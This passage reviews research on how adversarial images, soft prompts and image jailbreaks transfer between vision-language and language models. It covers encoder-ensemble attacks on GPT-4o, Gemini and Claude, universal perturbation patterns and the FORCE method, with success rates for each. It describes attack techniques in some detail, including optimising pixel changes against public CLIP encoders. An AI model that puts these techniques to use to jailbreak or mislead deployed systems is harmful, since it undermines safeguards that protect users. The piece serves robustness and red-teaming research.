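Gupta and colleagues then suppose that Q is a random rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. For a given length, the most damaging δ points along w. The share of its effect that carries over to the second network, the transfer ratio R, is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. R averages zero, because half of all random rotations make the attack push the second network the wrong way. Ignoring the sign, its average size is about

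√(2 / (πH))

In two dimensions the exact average is 64%, so much of an attack would often survive. With H = 4,096, the width of the internal vectors in many language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the average is 1.2%. The probability that |R| is at least t is at most 2·exp(−(H−1)t²/2), which is about 3 in a billion for t = 0.1 and H = 4,096.

The typical ratio falls with the square root of H, so halving it takes four times as many dimensions. Only the chance of exceeding a fixed ratio falls exponentially, so Gupta and colleagues are not quite right to summarise this as harm falling exponentially with the number of dimensions. The ratio is a share of the effect, so an attacker who could make δ 80 times as long would have about a one-in-five chance of fully making up the loss. The argument therefore only works if something limits the size of the change. In a VLM, pixel values have a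 minimum and a maximum, which presumably limits how far an image can push the backbone.

The same arithmetic reproduces the 2024 study's finding that images that jailbroke eight models failed on a ninth. If eight networks have different random rotations, their weight vectors point in nearly perpendicular directions, and an attacker can add these vectors together. Scaled back to the original length, the sum has about 35% (1/√8) of the best possible effect on each of the eight networks and still about 1.2% on a ninth. Adding more unrelated networks to the ensemble would never help, because their directions are unrelated to the ninth network's. Networks related to the ninth would help because their directions lie close to its own, which matches the success of ensembles of near-identical Prismatic models.

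### Classifiers that differ only in their random seed

To test the idea on real networks, Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet18 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. The classifiers differed only in their random seed, and each labelled about 95% of images correctly. Any two therefore agree on at least about 90% of images, which is reasonably close to the identical functions in the proof.

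The researchers took 20 images of one class and searched for a single change that would make a classifier assign all of them to another chosen class. They added the change either to the pixels or to the internal vectors at one of four depths. Pixel changes worked about as well on other classifiers as on the original classifier, or slightly less well. Changes to the internal vectors worked on the original but rarely on the others. They sometimes transferred partially, but only at the shallowest depth, perhaps because the networks have not yet diverged much there.

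Larger changes strengthened the attack on the source model but did not improve transfer. Optimising on three, five or seven classifiers did not improve transfer either, which is what the calculation with random rotations would predict for internal changes.

However, the limits on the pixel changes were loose. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as they commonly do, even the tightest limit let every pixel change by a quarter of the full range. That is enough to draw visible features of the target class, which a second classifier might well recognise too.

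Earlier work on classifiers is compatible with these results, though it can seem to contradict them. In *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Inkawhich and colleagues (2019) altered images to steer the features at a chosen layer of one classifier. Their method beat competition-winning methods by over 30% on measures of targeted attack, and they concluded that well-trained networks have similar abstract representations. However, their attack changed the pixels and used the internal features only as a target. In the two-network example, an attack of that kind transfers perfectly.

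### Soft prompts

A soft prompt is a series of optimised vectors placed before the embeddings of the user's words. Like a connector's output, these vectors need not correspond to any words, so a soft prompt is a text-only model's closest equivalent to an optimised image.

Gupta and colleagues optimised soft prompts on eight language models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, using AdvBench requests. They sorted the models into three groups by the width of their internal vectors, because a soft prompt only fits a model of the same width. They ran each attack five times. Soft prompts that jailbroke the model they were optimised on had almost no effect on the other models in its group.

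The attacks' success on the source model varied widely from run to run, which Gupta and colleagues list as a limitation. They also did not try text suffixes on the same eight models. For comparison, they cite Zou and colleagues' results on commercial systems, but those results come from different models and a different scoring method.

In a second, more convincing experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters on three different datasets and saved four checkpoints from each run. This gave them 13 models, including the original. Soft prompts transferred consistently among them, even between copies trained on different datasets, and many worked as well on the target as on the source. The type of attack and the attacker's freedom to adjust it were the same as before, but the source and target were now closely related.

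These copies had trained for at most 800 steps. The images in the Prismatic checkpoint experiment kept their effect best after a little extra training and lost most of it after two more epochs, so soft prompts might also fade with more training. A gradual loss fits the mathematical picture, because the transfer ratio falls gradually as training turns w̃ away from w.

### Two ways to measure similarity

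To check that the 13 models really were aligned, Gupta and colleagues ran 100 text samples through pairs of models and compared the vectors at the same layer, using two measures. Write aᵢ and bᵢ for the vectors that models A and B compute from sample i. The average cosine similarity is

(1/n) Σᵢ (aᵢ · bᵢ) / (‖aᵢ‖ ‖bᵢ‖)

It is 1 if the two models' vectors always point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) compares relations between samples instead:

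CKA = Tr(KL) / √(Tr(KK) · Tr(LL)), where Kᵢⱼ = aᵢ · aⱼ and Lᵢⱼ = bᵢ · bⱼ

It is high if samples that lie close together in one model also lie close together in the other.

| | 13 related checkpoints | Independent models |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine similarity | above 0.9 | below 0.05 |
| CKA | above 0.99 | from about 0.4 to 0.99 |
| Transfer of soft prompts | consistent | almost none |

Only cosine similarity separates the two groups cleanly. Rotating all of a model's vectors doesn't change the dot products between them, so it doesn't change CKA either. The two networks in the 90-degree example have a CKA of 1 and a cosine similarity of 0, and the internal attack fails between them. CKA therefore cannot detect the misalignment that, under the hypothesis, makes attacks fail. Gupta and colleagues' formula also omits the centring step that gives the measure its name. Without it, vectors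 that share a large common component will score close to 1 almost regardless of how else they differ.

Some researchers have argued that the internal representations of large models are converging as the models grow. Gupta and colleagues suggest that, if so, representation-space attacks might begin to transfer widely. But their proof implies that convergence only of the kind CKA measures would not be enough, since the models could still use different coordinates.

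The cosine could also give researchers a definition of "highly similar" that they can check before an attack, which Schaeffer and colleagues lacked. A useful test would compare the cosine with transfer across the nine Prismatic siblings, where transfer ranged from strong to absent. The reported values are all above 0.9 or below 0.05, so the middle of the scale is untested, and Gupta and colleagues report no measurements for the siblings.

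### Attacks placed after the connector

Gupta and colleagues also looked for the misalignment inside VLMs. They ran 100 CIFAR-10 images through VLMs of equal width and compared the vectors at the encoder's output, just after the connector, and in the last layer of the language backbone. No pair of models had similar vectors just after the connector, but VLMs with the same language backbone had highly similar vectors in the last layer.

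They then skipped the encoder and connector by directly optimising a change to the vectors that the connector outputs for an image. The optimisation procedure was the same as in the 2024 study. The changed vectors also jailbroke other VLMs, and the researchers conclude that the connector stops ordinary image jailbreaks from transferring.

This result fits poorly with Gupta and colleagues' hypothesis. If internal attacks transfer only between aligned models, and the models are not aligned just after the connector, an attack inserted there should fail. In their abstract, they describe the experiment as showing transfer between VLMs that are sufficiently aligned at that point. In the main text, however, they report that no pair was sufficiently aligned there, while in an appendix caption they report high CKA after the connector for some groups of models.

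In their own derivation, the effect of δ on the second network is w̃ · δ, which does not include φ̃. Transfer therefore depends on whether the later part of each model reacts to the added vector in the same way, not on whether the two models place ordinary images in the same region. In the proof, these two conditions go together because w̃ exactly compensates for the rotation of φ̃, but in VLMs one can hold without the other. Two VLMs built on the same language backbone may have quite different connectors, and so produce dissimilar vectors for the same photograph, while their backbones still react similarly to a given change. The experiment would then repeat the finding that soft prompts transfer between fine-tuned copies of one language model.

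Whether that happened depends on which VLMs Gupta and colleagues used. When they discuss the result, they do not say whether the source and target VLMs shared a backbone. Equal width does not show that they did, because Llama, Mistral and Qwen models of about 8 billion parameters all have the same width. If the changes also transferred between VLMs with unrelated backbones, the result would be hard to reconcile with the failure of soft prompts to transfer between unrelated language models.

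The experiment does not provide a usable attack, because an outsider cannot insert vectors after another system's connector and there may be no image that produces them.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* claims that aligning the representations restores transfer for both image jailbreaks and attacks on language models. The 2025 experiments do not test this stronger claim, because they compare related models with unrelated ones and never align two unrelated models. Restoring transfer that way would be much better evidence that misalignment causes the failures.

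### Pixels are a shared input too

The most serious objection to the hypothesis comes from its own proof. All VLMs receive the same pixels, so if two VLMs computed the same function of image and text, every image jailbreak would transfer perfectly between them, however different their internal coordinates. For example, one could rotate the vectors inside a VLM and adjust the connector and backbone to match, and every jailbreak made on the original would still work. When a jailbreak fails on a second VLM, the two models must therefore differ in their overall response to the image, and a rotation cannot cause that difference.

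Connectors in different VLMs handle ordinary pictures similarly enough that both models describe a dog as a dog, but they handle optimised images differently. This may be because training determines only how a connector handles the features that occur in ordinary pictures. If the encoder's features had three coordinates and photographs varied in only two of them, training would fix how the connector maps those two and leave its weights for the third near their random starting values. An optimised image could vary the third coordinate, which each model's connector would map differently.

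This would fit the partial transfer among Prismatic siblings, whose connectors all had the same starting values, but not the failure on the two-stage model, whose connector also started from those values. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a random rotation, and suggest that a fuller theory would include the effects of starting values and training data order.

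Text is also less of a shared input than the hypothesis implies, because each language model maps tokens to vectors with a table it learned for itself. Zou and colleagues' suffixes even transferred between models that split text into different tokens. However, language models learn this mapping from vast amounts of text, while LLaVA-1.5's connector learned its own from about 1.2 million examples. How similarly two models respond to unusual inputs may depend more on the amount of training than on the type of input.

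Similarity between models also affects the transfer of text attacks. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) found that a text jailbreak is more likely to transfer when it works strongly on the source model and the two models have similar representations. Training the source model only on the target's harmless answers made attacks transfer better. *One Leak Away* (2025) examined text jailbreaks on fine-tuned copies of Llama 2 Chat. A simple classifier used the original model's vectors for a prompt to predict whether the prompt would jailbreak a copy that was not in the classifier's training data. With vectors from roughly the fifteenth layer onwards, it was right about 75% of the time or more. Data-space and representation-space attacks therefore seem to differ only in degree. Both need the target to process the attack much as the source did, and models process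 text similarly over a wider range of inputs than images.

### Text and images from the same source

If a shared list of tokens is what lets text attacks transfer, images should transfer between Chameleon models, which turn pictures into tokens from a fixed list. The researchers who attacked Chameleon, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, optimised universal images and text suffixes on the smaller version. They tried both on the larger one, Chameleon 30B, and on LLaVA-1.6, an adapter-based model built on Llama 3. These are the attack success rates on 80 requests:

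| Input | Chameleon 30B | LLaVA-1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| Six universal images | 0.0% each | 10.0% each |
| Three universal text suffixes | 2.5%, 5.0% and 6.3% | 7.5%, 21.3% and 41.3% |

This experiment used the same source model, target models and requests for text and image attacks, and few others compare the two so directly. On LLaVA-1.6, the images succeeded on one more request than the baseline, while the best text suffix succeeded on 26 more. Results varied widely between suffixes, and one did slightly worse than no attack.

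The larger Chameleon is a poor test of the token hypothesis. It refused 98.8% of the requests with no attack, and the best suffix succeeded on only five of the 80. The image attacks may therefore have failed as much because this model is hard to jailbreak as because they used images. Rando and colleagues note that the Chameleon models often refuse harmless requests too.

### Too many possible images

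In their conjecture, Schaeffer and colleagues count the inputs an attacker can choose from, rather than coordinates. A 20-token suffix from a vocabulary of at most 160,000 tokens has at most 160,000²⁰ possible versions, or about 10^104, which they round to 10^100. A 512 by 512 pixel image has 786,432 colour values with 256 levels each, so there are 256^786,432 possible images, or roughly 10^1,894,000, which they round to 10^2,000,000.

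Some invented odds show why this could matter. Suppose one picture in 10^1,000 jailbreaks a given model by exploiting a quirk of that model, and that different models' quirks are unrelated. Then one picture in 10^8,000 jailbreaks eight models at once, which still leaves about 10^1,886,000 such pictures. Almost none of them would work on a ninth model. Now suppose one suffix in 10^20 jailbreaks a given model. If the quirks are again unrelated, one in 10^160 would jailbreak all eight, and there are far too few suffixes to expect even one by chance. If a search does find one, the models probably share a weakness that a ninth may have too.

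Schaeffer and colleagues infer that adding models to an ensemble is unlikely to be enough to make image attacks transfer, and that attackers may need to constrain the image or change the optimisation.

But a large number of possible inputs does not prevent transfer by itself. CIFAR-10 thumbnails have 3,072 colour values, which allows about 10^7,400 pictures, yet pixel changes transferred well between Gupta and colleagues' classifiers. Soft prompts have hundreds of thousands of continuously adjustable numbers in the larger models, and they transferred well among the Llama 3 checkpoints. The number of possible inputs seems to matter only when the source and target models also differ enough for there to be quirks to exploit.

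Chen and colleagues found that transfer was equally poor with and without a limit on how far each pixel may change. This comparison is a weak test of the conjecture, because even if each colour value could move only 16 levels up or down, it would have 33 possible settings, and the attacker would still have about 10^1,190,000 pictures to choose from.

The two explanations overlap considerably. In the example with random rotations, the attack succeeds on eight networks because thousands of dimensions are enough to fit all eight at once, and it fails on the ninth because that network uses different coordinates. Both explanations are also compatible with a third idea, that optimised images sit in narrow dips in the source model's loss that even a slightly different model does not share.

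Chameleon provides a limited test of the conjecture that excess freedom prevents transfer. In Rando and colleagues' approximation of its tokeniser, each of 1,024 positions takes one of 16,384 entries, so the language model can receive at most 16,384^1,024 different images, or about 10^4,300. That exponent is less than 1/400 of the one for pixels, yet the jailbreak images still did not transfer to the larger Chameleon. If excess freedom is the cause, even 10^4,300 possible images are too many.

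They may well be, since there are only about 10^104 suffixes. One of the attack's two variants also searched among continuous vectors, so the token list did not restrict it during the search. The count does not apply to LLaVA-1.6, because that model reads the picture through its own encoder and can respond to differences that Chameleon's tokeniser discards.

A sharper test would let the attack change only 20 of Chameleon's image tokens and take the rest from an ordinary photograph. The attack would then have at most about 10^84 possible images to choose from, roughly the number of possible suffixes. For LLaVA-1.6, the test would also have to restrict the pixels. If these images transferred about as well as suffixes do, the larger number of options in an unrestricted image attack would be the better explanation for its failure to transfer. If they still failed, the cause would more likely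 be differences in how the models process images.

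## Images that change what a model sees

Images altered to change what a VLM describes often transfer to other models. Researchers have repeatedly edited photographs so that a VLM reports, for example, a sports car instead of an armchair, and the same photographs mislead models that weren't used to make them. In 2025, one group reported that such images fooled OpenAI's closed models more than 90% of the time. Misaligned coordinates or an excess of possible images could in principle have prevented this, since either could stop any optimised image from transferring.

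A shared encoder should matter most for images that change what a model sees, because an adapter-based model gets all its information about an image from its encoder.

### Attacking the encoder alone

An attack of this kind usually needs no VLM at all. The attacker takes a photograph, a second picture that shows what the model should report instead, and one or more public encoders such as CLIP. A program then makes small pixel changes that raise

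cos( V(altered photograph), V(target picture) )

where V is again the encoder. With several encoders, the program averages over them. Some attacks use a caption as the target, since CLIP's training gives a picture and its caption similar features. Others have no target and simply push the features away from those of the original photograph. A limit keeps the change small, in most of this research by letting each colour value move by only 4 to 16 of its 256 levels.

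The loss in the 2024 jailbreak study included the language backbone's probability of giving a harmful response, but the loss here does not involve the backbone. If the features of an armchair image come to resemble those of a car, the connector and backbone only have to process them as usual to describe a car. A jailbreak has to make them produce a response that safety training was meant to prevent.

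Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, used public encoders such as CLIP and BLIP to alter photographs, then tested them on MiniGPT-4, LLaVA, BLIP-2 and two other open models. They report a high success rate. In one example, BLIP-2 correctly described an avocado-shaped armchair. After the image was altered with a sketch of a Porsche as the target, the model described it as a pencil drawing of a sports car.

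They compared two targets, a sentence and a picture generated from that sentence. These are the similarities to the sentence that one CLIP encoder computed:

| Image | Similarity to the target sentence |
|---|---|
| Unrelated photograph | 0.14 |
| Picture generated from the sentence | 0.31 |
| Photograph altered to match the picture | 0.30 |
| Photograph altered to match the sentence | 0.57 |

The last image matches the sentence almost twice as well as a genuine picture of its content does, most likely because it exploits a peculiarity of that encoder. The photograph altered to match the picture scores no higher than the picture itself. Yet it works better as an attack on other models, according to Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*. Among the variants Li and colleagues compared, the one whose images came closest to the target on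 the source encoders also had the lowest success rate on closed models. A close fit to the source can therefore be a bad sign for transfer, as Zou and colleagues similarly suspected when their text suffixes became less effective late in the optimisation.

### Success rates on closed models

Later in 2023, Dong and colleagues attacked Google's chatbot Bard, whose weights were not public. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reports that their attack succeeded on 22% of image descriptions and that Bard refused to answer in another 5% of cases.

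Li and colleagues report much higher rates. Their method uses three public CLIP encoders to make the altered photograph carry recognisable details of the target picture. They altered 100 photographs by at most 16 levels and asked each closed model to describe the result. For the main measure, a language model compared this description with the closed model's description of the target picture and rated their similarity from 0 to 1. Any rating above 0.3 counted as a success. They also labelled each target picture with several keywords and counted how many appeared in the description.

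| Closed model | Similarity above 0.3 | At least one keyword | All keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 82% | 13% |
| GPT-4.5 | 95% | 82% | 15% |
| o1 | 94% | 83% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78% | 75% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 81% | 78% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 31% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37% | 30% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 35% | 30% | 6% |

The "over 90%" in the paper's title refers to the first three rows and the most lenient measure. The judge's instructions describe a rating between 0.3 and 0.5 as "same general theme but different descriptions", so an attack can count as a success even if the model names the wrong object. When the researchers repeated the test with 1,000 photographs, the success rate on GPT-4o was 87% at the 0.3 threshold, 61% at 0.5, 40% at 0.7 and 6% at 0.9. A rating above 0.5 roughly means that both descriptions have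 the same subject. At that threshold, the attack worked on Gemini 2.0 in 44% of cases and on Claude 3.5 in about 6%.

Li and colleagues report no success rate for unaltered photographs, which could resemble the target by chance, but their comparison with earlier attacks largely makes up for this. Zhao and colleagues' method, which used a single encoder and the same limit, succeeded on 0 to 2% of photographs across GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5, so chance can hardly account for more than that. Dong and colleagues' method succeeded on 4 to 9%, and the best earlier attack on 23 to 48%. The effect on OpenAI's and Google's models is real and large, even if the headline figure overstates it.

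The rate also depends heavily on the limit. On GPT-4o it was still 82% at 8 levels but fell to 26% at 4. On Claude 3.5 it was 5% at 8 levels and 1% at 4, no better than chance. All these models date from early 2025 or before, and the rates may not hold for their replacements.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, a different group from the one that built LLaVA, used twelve CLIP encoders and aimed at five everyday objects. They altered 100 photographs and counted a success if the model's description mentioned the object. Their targets were six commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and three open ones. The table gives the lowest and highest rate among the nine:

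| Object | Changes of up to 8 levels | Changes of up to 16 levels |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 40–75% | 88–99% |
| Bird | 38–69% | 80–97% |
| Ship | 35–65% | 79–92% |
| Deer | 29–52% | 74–92% |
| Car | 16–28% | 42–55% |

On GPT-4o, the average success rate over all five objects is 86%. Liu and colleagues summarise the result as over 90%, which is true only of cats, ships and birds. On Claude 3.5 the average is 73%, far above the 29% that Li and colleagues measured on the same model. Liu and colleagues used twelve encoders instead of three, which may explain some of the gap. They also used common objects and a test that requires the model only to mention the object. These choices probably explain some of the gap too, but the studies differ in too many ways to say how much.

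They also measured the benefit of adding source models. With between 1 and 64 image classifiers as sources, the success rate on other classifiers followed

success rate = α log T + C

where T is the number of source models and α and C are constants fitted to the data. Every doubling of T therefore adds about the same number of percentage points, until the rate nears its ceiling. The pattern also held on VLMs, whether the sources were classifiers or CLIP encoders. In the 2024 jailbreak study, by contrast, going from one dissimilar source model to eight gained nothing. If each encoder had only its own unrelated weaknesses, extra encoders would not help here either. The steady gain is good evidence that encoders have weaknesses in common.

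### One pattern for every photograph

The attacks described so far compute a separate change for each photograph. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) looked for a single pattern that makes models misread any photograph it is added to. They used no target picture and only pushed the photograph's features away from their original values, changing each pixel value by at most 12 levels. They computed the pattern using encoders drawn from a pool of up to 64 CLIP-type encoders.

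The pool left out every encoder in the target models, so the results show how well such attacks work when source and target do not share an encoder.

What Huang and colleagues call an attack success rate is a relative loss of performance. If a model's caption score falls from 100 to 70, the rate is 30%, even if no single caption is completely wrong. The unaltered score is built into this measure, so it needs no separate baseline. These are the losses with the pool of 64:

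| Model | Captions (MSCOCO) | Questions (OK-VQA) | Questions (VizWiz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | 53% | 28% | 42% |
| LLaVA | 30% | 32% | 40% |
| BLIP-2 | 64% | 54% | 67% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 29% | 18% | 4% |

The best of six earlier patterns lowered the caption scores by 12 to 23%. The new pattern did considerably better, but it is still far from a reliable attack because most of the models kept at least half of their performance.

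A larger pool of source encoders helped here too. On nine encoders outside the pool, the average loss in image classification was 48% with a single source encoder, 69% with a pool of 16, 74% with 32 and 76% with 64. Doubling the pool from 16 to 32 added about 5 points and doubling it again added about 2, so the benefit may be levelling off.

### Does the target need the attacked encoder?

The clearest evidence about sharing an encoder comes from OpenFlamingo and LLaVA, which both use CLIP but have different language backbones and different connectors between encoder and backbone. For *Robust CLIP* (2024), researchers altered photographs by at most 4 levels to attack each model, then tested them on the other. The caption scores show that the attack transferred in both directions, which surprised the researchers.

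A shared encoder can be enough for an attack image to transfer between models when the aim is a wrong description, but it was not enough in the 2024 jailbreak result, where the aim was to make the model comply with harmful requests.

The same researchers replaced the target's encoder with a version of CLIP that they had trained to withstand small pixel changes, and the transferred photographs stopped working. This fits the idea that the target must contain the attacked encoder but does not establish it, because the replacement has different weights and is also harder to disturb in general. An ordinary encoder with different weights would have been a better control.

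Huang and colleagues' results show that transfer does not require a shared encoder, at least with a larger limit and many source encoders. The results on closed models are weaker evidence for this, because nobody outside the companies knows which encoders those models contain, and one could be derived from a public CLIP model.

It is harder to say how much a shared encoder helps attacks transfer, because none of these studies compares one with an ordinary unshared encoder under the same limit and the same goal. Photographs transferred between OpenFlamingo and LLaVA at a limit of 4 levels, whereas Li and colleagues' attack at that limit succeeded 26% of the time on GPT-4o and almost never on Claude. But the first attack only had to make captions worse, which is much easier than producing a particular description, as the second had to do. When Liu and colleagues ran an attack with no target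 on classifiers, they had to lower the limit to 2 levels to keep the success rate from reaching 100%.

Some evidence does suggest that similarity between encoders matters by degrees. Huang and colleagues found that attacks made on convolutional networks, an older type of image model, worked poorly on vision transformers, the type that most VLMs use. Attacks made on vision transformers worked on both. Li and colleagues removed their source encoders one at a time:

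| Source encoders | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| Without the one that reads 32-pixel patches | 91% | 81% | 3% |
| Without the one that reads 16-pixel patches | 85% | 76% | 17% |
| Without the largest, which reads 14-pixel patches | 66% | 39% | 17% |

Removing the encoder with the coarsest patches made no clear difference on GPT-4o and Gemini, but it nearly eliminated the attack's success on Claude. Li and colleagues think Claude responds more to overall structure and the other two more to fine detail. Each company's encoder may also just resemble a different public one. Either way, the attack depends on something specific to how the target processes images, even when the target is a closed model.

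The models that reason at length before answering were about as easy to fool as their standard versions, with a difference of at most 3 points for both Gemini and Claude. Li and colleagues suggest that each pair has similar vision components and that the reasoning happens only in text. If so, the reasoning starts from a false description of the image, with no independent way to check it.

A shared encoder passes the disturbance on, but the rest of the model affects how much damage it does. BLIP-2 often uses the same encoder as MiniGPT-4, yet the same pattern reduced BLIP-2's score on VizWiz questions by 67% and MiniGPT-4's by only 4%. If the two models in this test did share an encoder, they received identical features and the difference arose later. Scoring may explain part of the difference, because if a model does badly on the original photographs, its score can't fall much further. OpenFlamingo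 and LLaVA had similar losses on both sets of questions, but OpenFlamingo lost much more on captions.

### Why descriptions may transfer when jailbreaks do not

One explanation could reconcile these results with the failure of image jailbreaks to transfer, though none of the studies set out to test it. Encoders trained on similar pictures and captions may produce features that carry much the same information about what an image shows, and each VLM's connector and backbone have learned to turn ordinary features like these into a correct description. If an attack gives a picture of an armchair the features of a car, the models should therefore all describe a car. They have no such common training in how visual features lead to a refusal or away from one, so a picture that suppresses refusals in one model may not do so in another.

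To make VLMs describe an image as a cat, an attacker only has to imitate the features of an ordinary cat photograph, which all of them already describe as a cat. No known ordinary photograph makes every VLM comply with harmful requests, so an attacker optimising a jailbreak image has no common example to imitate.

If this is right, the difficulty of an attack should depend more on what the image is meant to show than on which model receives it. Liu and colleagues' results fit this prediction well. With changes of up to 16 levels, the car was the hardest of the five objects on all nine models, and the cat was the easiest or tied for easiest. The gap between car and cat is much wider than the gap between any two models on the same object. A badly chosen picture of a car could also produce this ranking, but only if it worked badly on all nine models. Jailbreaks show the opposite pattern, with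 success depending almost entirely on whether the attacker optimised the image against that model.

If the inference is right, transferable changes should also contain recognisable features instead of noise. Liu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both observed that their changes became easier for people to recognise as they used more source encoders. However, the features the encoders share don't fully match what people see. Many of Huang and colleagues' patterns look to people like buildings with scraps of lettering, but CLIP encoders associate them with unrelated things, such as cheese. Encoders trained on satellite images produced patterns that resemble satellite images, which supports the idea that the shared features come from the training data.

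Arguably, some of this is hardly an attack. If the altered photograph contains a faint but real picture of a cat, a model that reports a cat is partly right, and it is unsurprising that other models report one too. Liu and colleagues come close to conceding this when they write that with limits of 16 levels or more, the influence of the original photograph fades and the task "degenerates to an image generation task". The objection is weaker at 8 levels, where GPT-4o still mentioned the intended cat, ship or bird in more than half the cases. The objection also doesn't really count against the reconciliation that images transfer when they carry content many encoders detect.

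Gupta and colleagues hypothesise that optimised images should transfer only between aligned models. Attacks that change how a model describes an image do not fit this easily, because they transfer between models whose connectors produce quite different vectors. Transfer must therefore depend on what the image makes the model do, as well as on the fact that the attack is an image.

The main weakness of this reconciliation is that the two bodies of research differ in more than the attacker's goal. The jailbreak study optimised images through whole VLMs, with no limit on how much the pixels could change and at most eight dissimilar source models. The attacks on closed models used encoders alone and limited pixel changes tightly, and Huang and colleagues used as many as 64 encoders. Any of these choices might help an image transfer. The pixel limit alone is unlikely to be responsible, because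 Chen and colleagues' jailbreaks failed to transfer both with a limit and without one. The photographs exchanged between OpenFlamingo and LLaVA are closer to the jailbreak study, since the researchers made each set against a single VLM, but those photographs only had to spoil a caption.

An experiment could separate the explanations by varying only the attack's goal. Researchers could take pairs of Prismatic models that share an encoder, a language backbone or neither, and optimise images through the whole source model under the same limit for every goal. One set of images would make the model name a chosen wrong object, another would make it comply with harmful requests, and a third would make it do something harmless and unrelated to the picture, such as answering every question in French.

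The third set matters because a jailbreak, unlike a false description, changes the model's behaviour instead of its account of the picture and has to overcome safety training. If only the wrong objects transferred, changes to what a model sees would transfer, but changes to how it behaves would not. If the French answers also transferred, the obstacle to transferring jailbreaks would be refusals specifically. If even the wrong objects failed to transfer, the earlier successes would be due more to how attackers made the images than to any agreement between encoders. Bailey and colleagues' early failure to make a fixed sentence transfer is only weak evidence for the first outcome, because their two models had different encoders.

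## Later attacks that cross model families

Schaeffer and colleagues expected that image jailbreaks would transfer only if the attacker constrained the image or changed the optimisation objective. In 2025 and 2026, several groups tried this and reported images that work on models from other developers. The reported success rates often combine the effect of the image with the effects of added text, repeated attempts or a target model that rarely refuses anyway.

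### Why ordinary jailbreak images are fragile

In *FORCE*, Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025) first studied why images made by the ordinary attack fail on other models. They used the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, changed each colour value by at most 32 of its 256 levels, and optimised the image only to make the model begin its answer by agreeing.

Their main explanation is that the optimisation stops in a sharp minimum, a narrow dip in the loss. Near the bottom of a dip, a step of size s raises the loss by roughly

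rise = ½ · c · s²

where c is the curvature. The larger c is, the sharper the minimum. If one dip has four times the curvature of another, an image in it can tolerate only half as large a step before the loss rises by the same amount.

When Lin and colleagues changed the image's pixels by 0.03 in the direction that most weakened the attack, the loss rose from almost zero to above 0.28, which they count as a failed attack. They also left the image alone and changed the model's weights, to imitate moving the image to another model. A change of 0.0002 was enough to break the attack.

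Their threshold for failure is strict. Under their formula, a model with a loss of 0.28 still has a 76% chance of writing exactly the intended opening. The chance is lower if their software averages the loss over tokens, as is common.

Sharp minima are a good explanation for why images lose their effect on later checkpoints and fine-tuned copies, whose weights differ only slightly from the source model's. They explain less about transfer to unrelated models. LLaVA-1.5 and a model from another developer differ much more, and their weights do not correspond one to one. A flatter minimum may be a sign that an image relies on something more general, but flatness alone can't make the image work on such a different model.

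Lin and colleagues also tested what the jailbreak images rely on. They mixed the internal vectors that a jailbreak image produces at one layer of the model with those from an ordinary picture. At the 31st layer, the attack still worked when the ordinary picture made up 40% of the mix, but at the 11th layer it worked only when the ordinary picture made up less than 10%. They conclude that the attack depends on features in the early layers that are specific to one model.

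A simpler possible explanation for this pattern is that a vector near the end of the network undergoes little further processing, so a mixture that is mostly jailbreak may keep its effect there whatever the image relies on. Mixing two ordinary photographs that lead to different answers would test whether early layers are always this sensitive.

The third test removed parts of the image by spatial frequency. Low frequencies carry broad shapes, and high frequencies carry fine detail. After 150 to 250 steps of optimisation, the attack depended mostly on low frequencies, as recognition of ordinary pictures does. By 750 steps, removing a single high-frequency band made it fail. After 900 steps, an attack restricted to high frequencies reached a loss of 0.08, compared with 0.36 for one restricted to low frequencies. High frequencies therefore seem to give the optimiser a shortcut that improves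 the fit to the source model late in the run.

### One image or a hundred

Lin and colleagues' attack, FORCE, steers the optimisation towards flatter regions and away from fine detail. They report that, on the 100 harmful requests in MaliciousInstruct, it raises the transfer rate of attacks optimised on LLaVA-1.5 from 61% to 69% against LLaVA-1.6, and from 53% to 64% against Idefics3, a model built on Llama 3.

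For each request, though, Lin and colleagues made up to 100 different images and counted a success if any of them worked. They also report results with a single image:

| Target | One image, ordinary attack | One image, FORCE | Up to 100 images, ordinary attack | Up to 100 images, FORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 26% | 26% | 61% | 69% |
| InstructBLIP | 53% | 55% | 84% | 92% |
| Idefics3 | 36% | 42% | 53% | 64% |
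| Llama 3.2 Vision | 1% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1% | 4% | 5% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1% | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 2% | 1% | 2% |

With one image, FORCE gains between 0 and 6 requests out of 100, which could be due to chance. With up to 100 images, it gains 8 points on LLaVA-1.6 and 11 on Idefics3, both between one and two standard errors. AdvBench gives better evidence because it has 520 requests. On it, the success rate rose from 35% to 44% on LLaVA-1.6, or about three standard errors, and from 30% to 36% on Idefics3, or about two. FORCE probably improves modestly on the ordinary attack.

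These results do not show whether either attack transfers at all, because they do not include the rate of harmful answers without an attack. This omission is serious because repeated attempts can make even a low rate look high. If a model gave a harmful answer 1% of the time regardless of the image, 100 attempts would produce at least one harmful answer for 63% of requests (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A fair baseline would try each request with 100 ordinary photographs.

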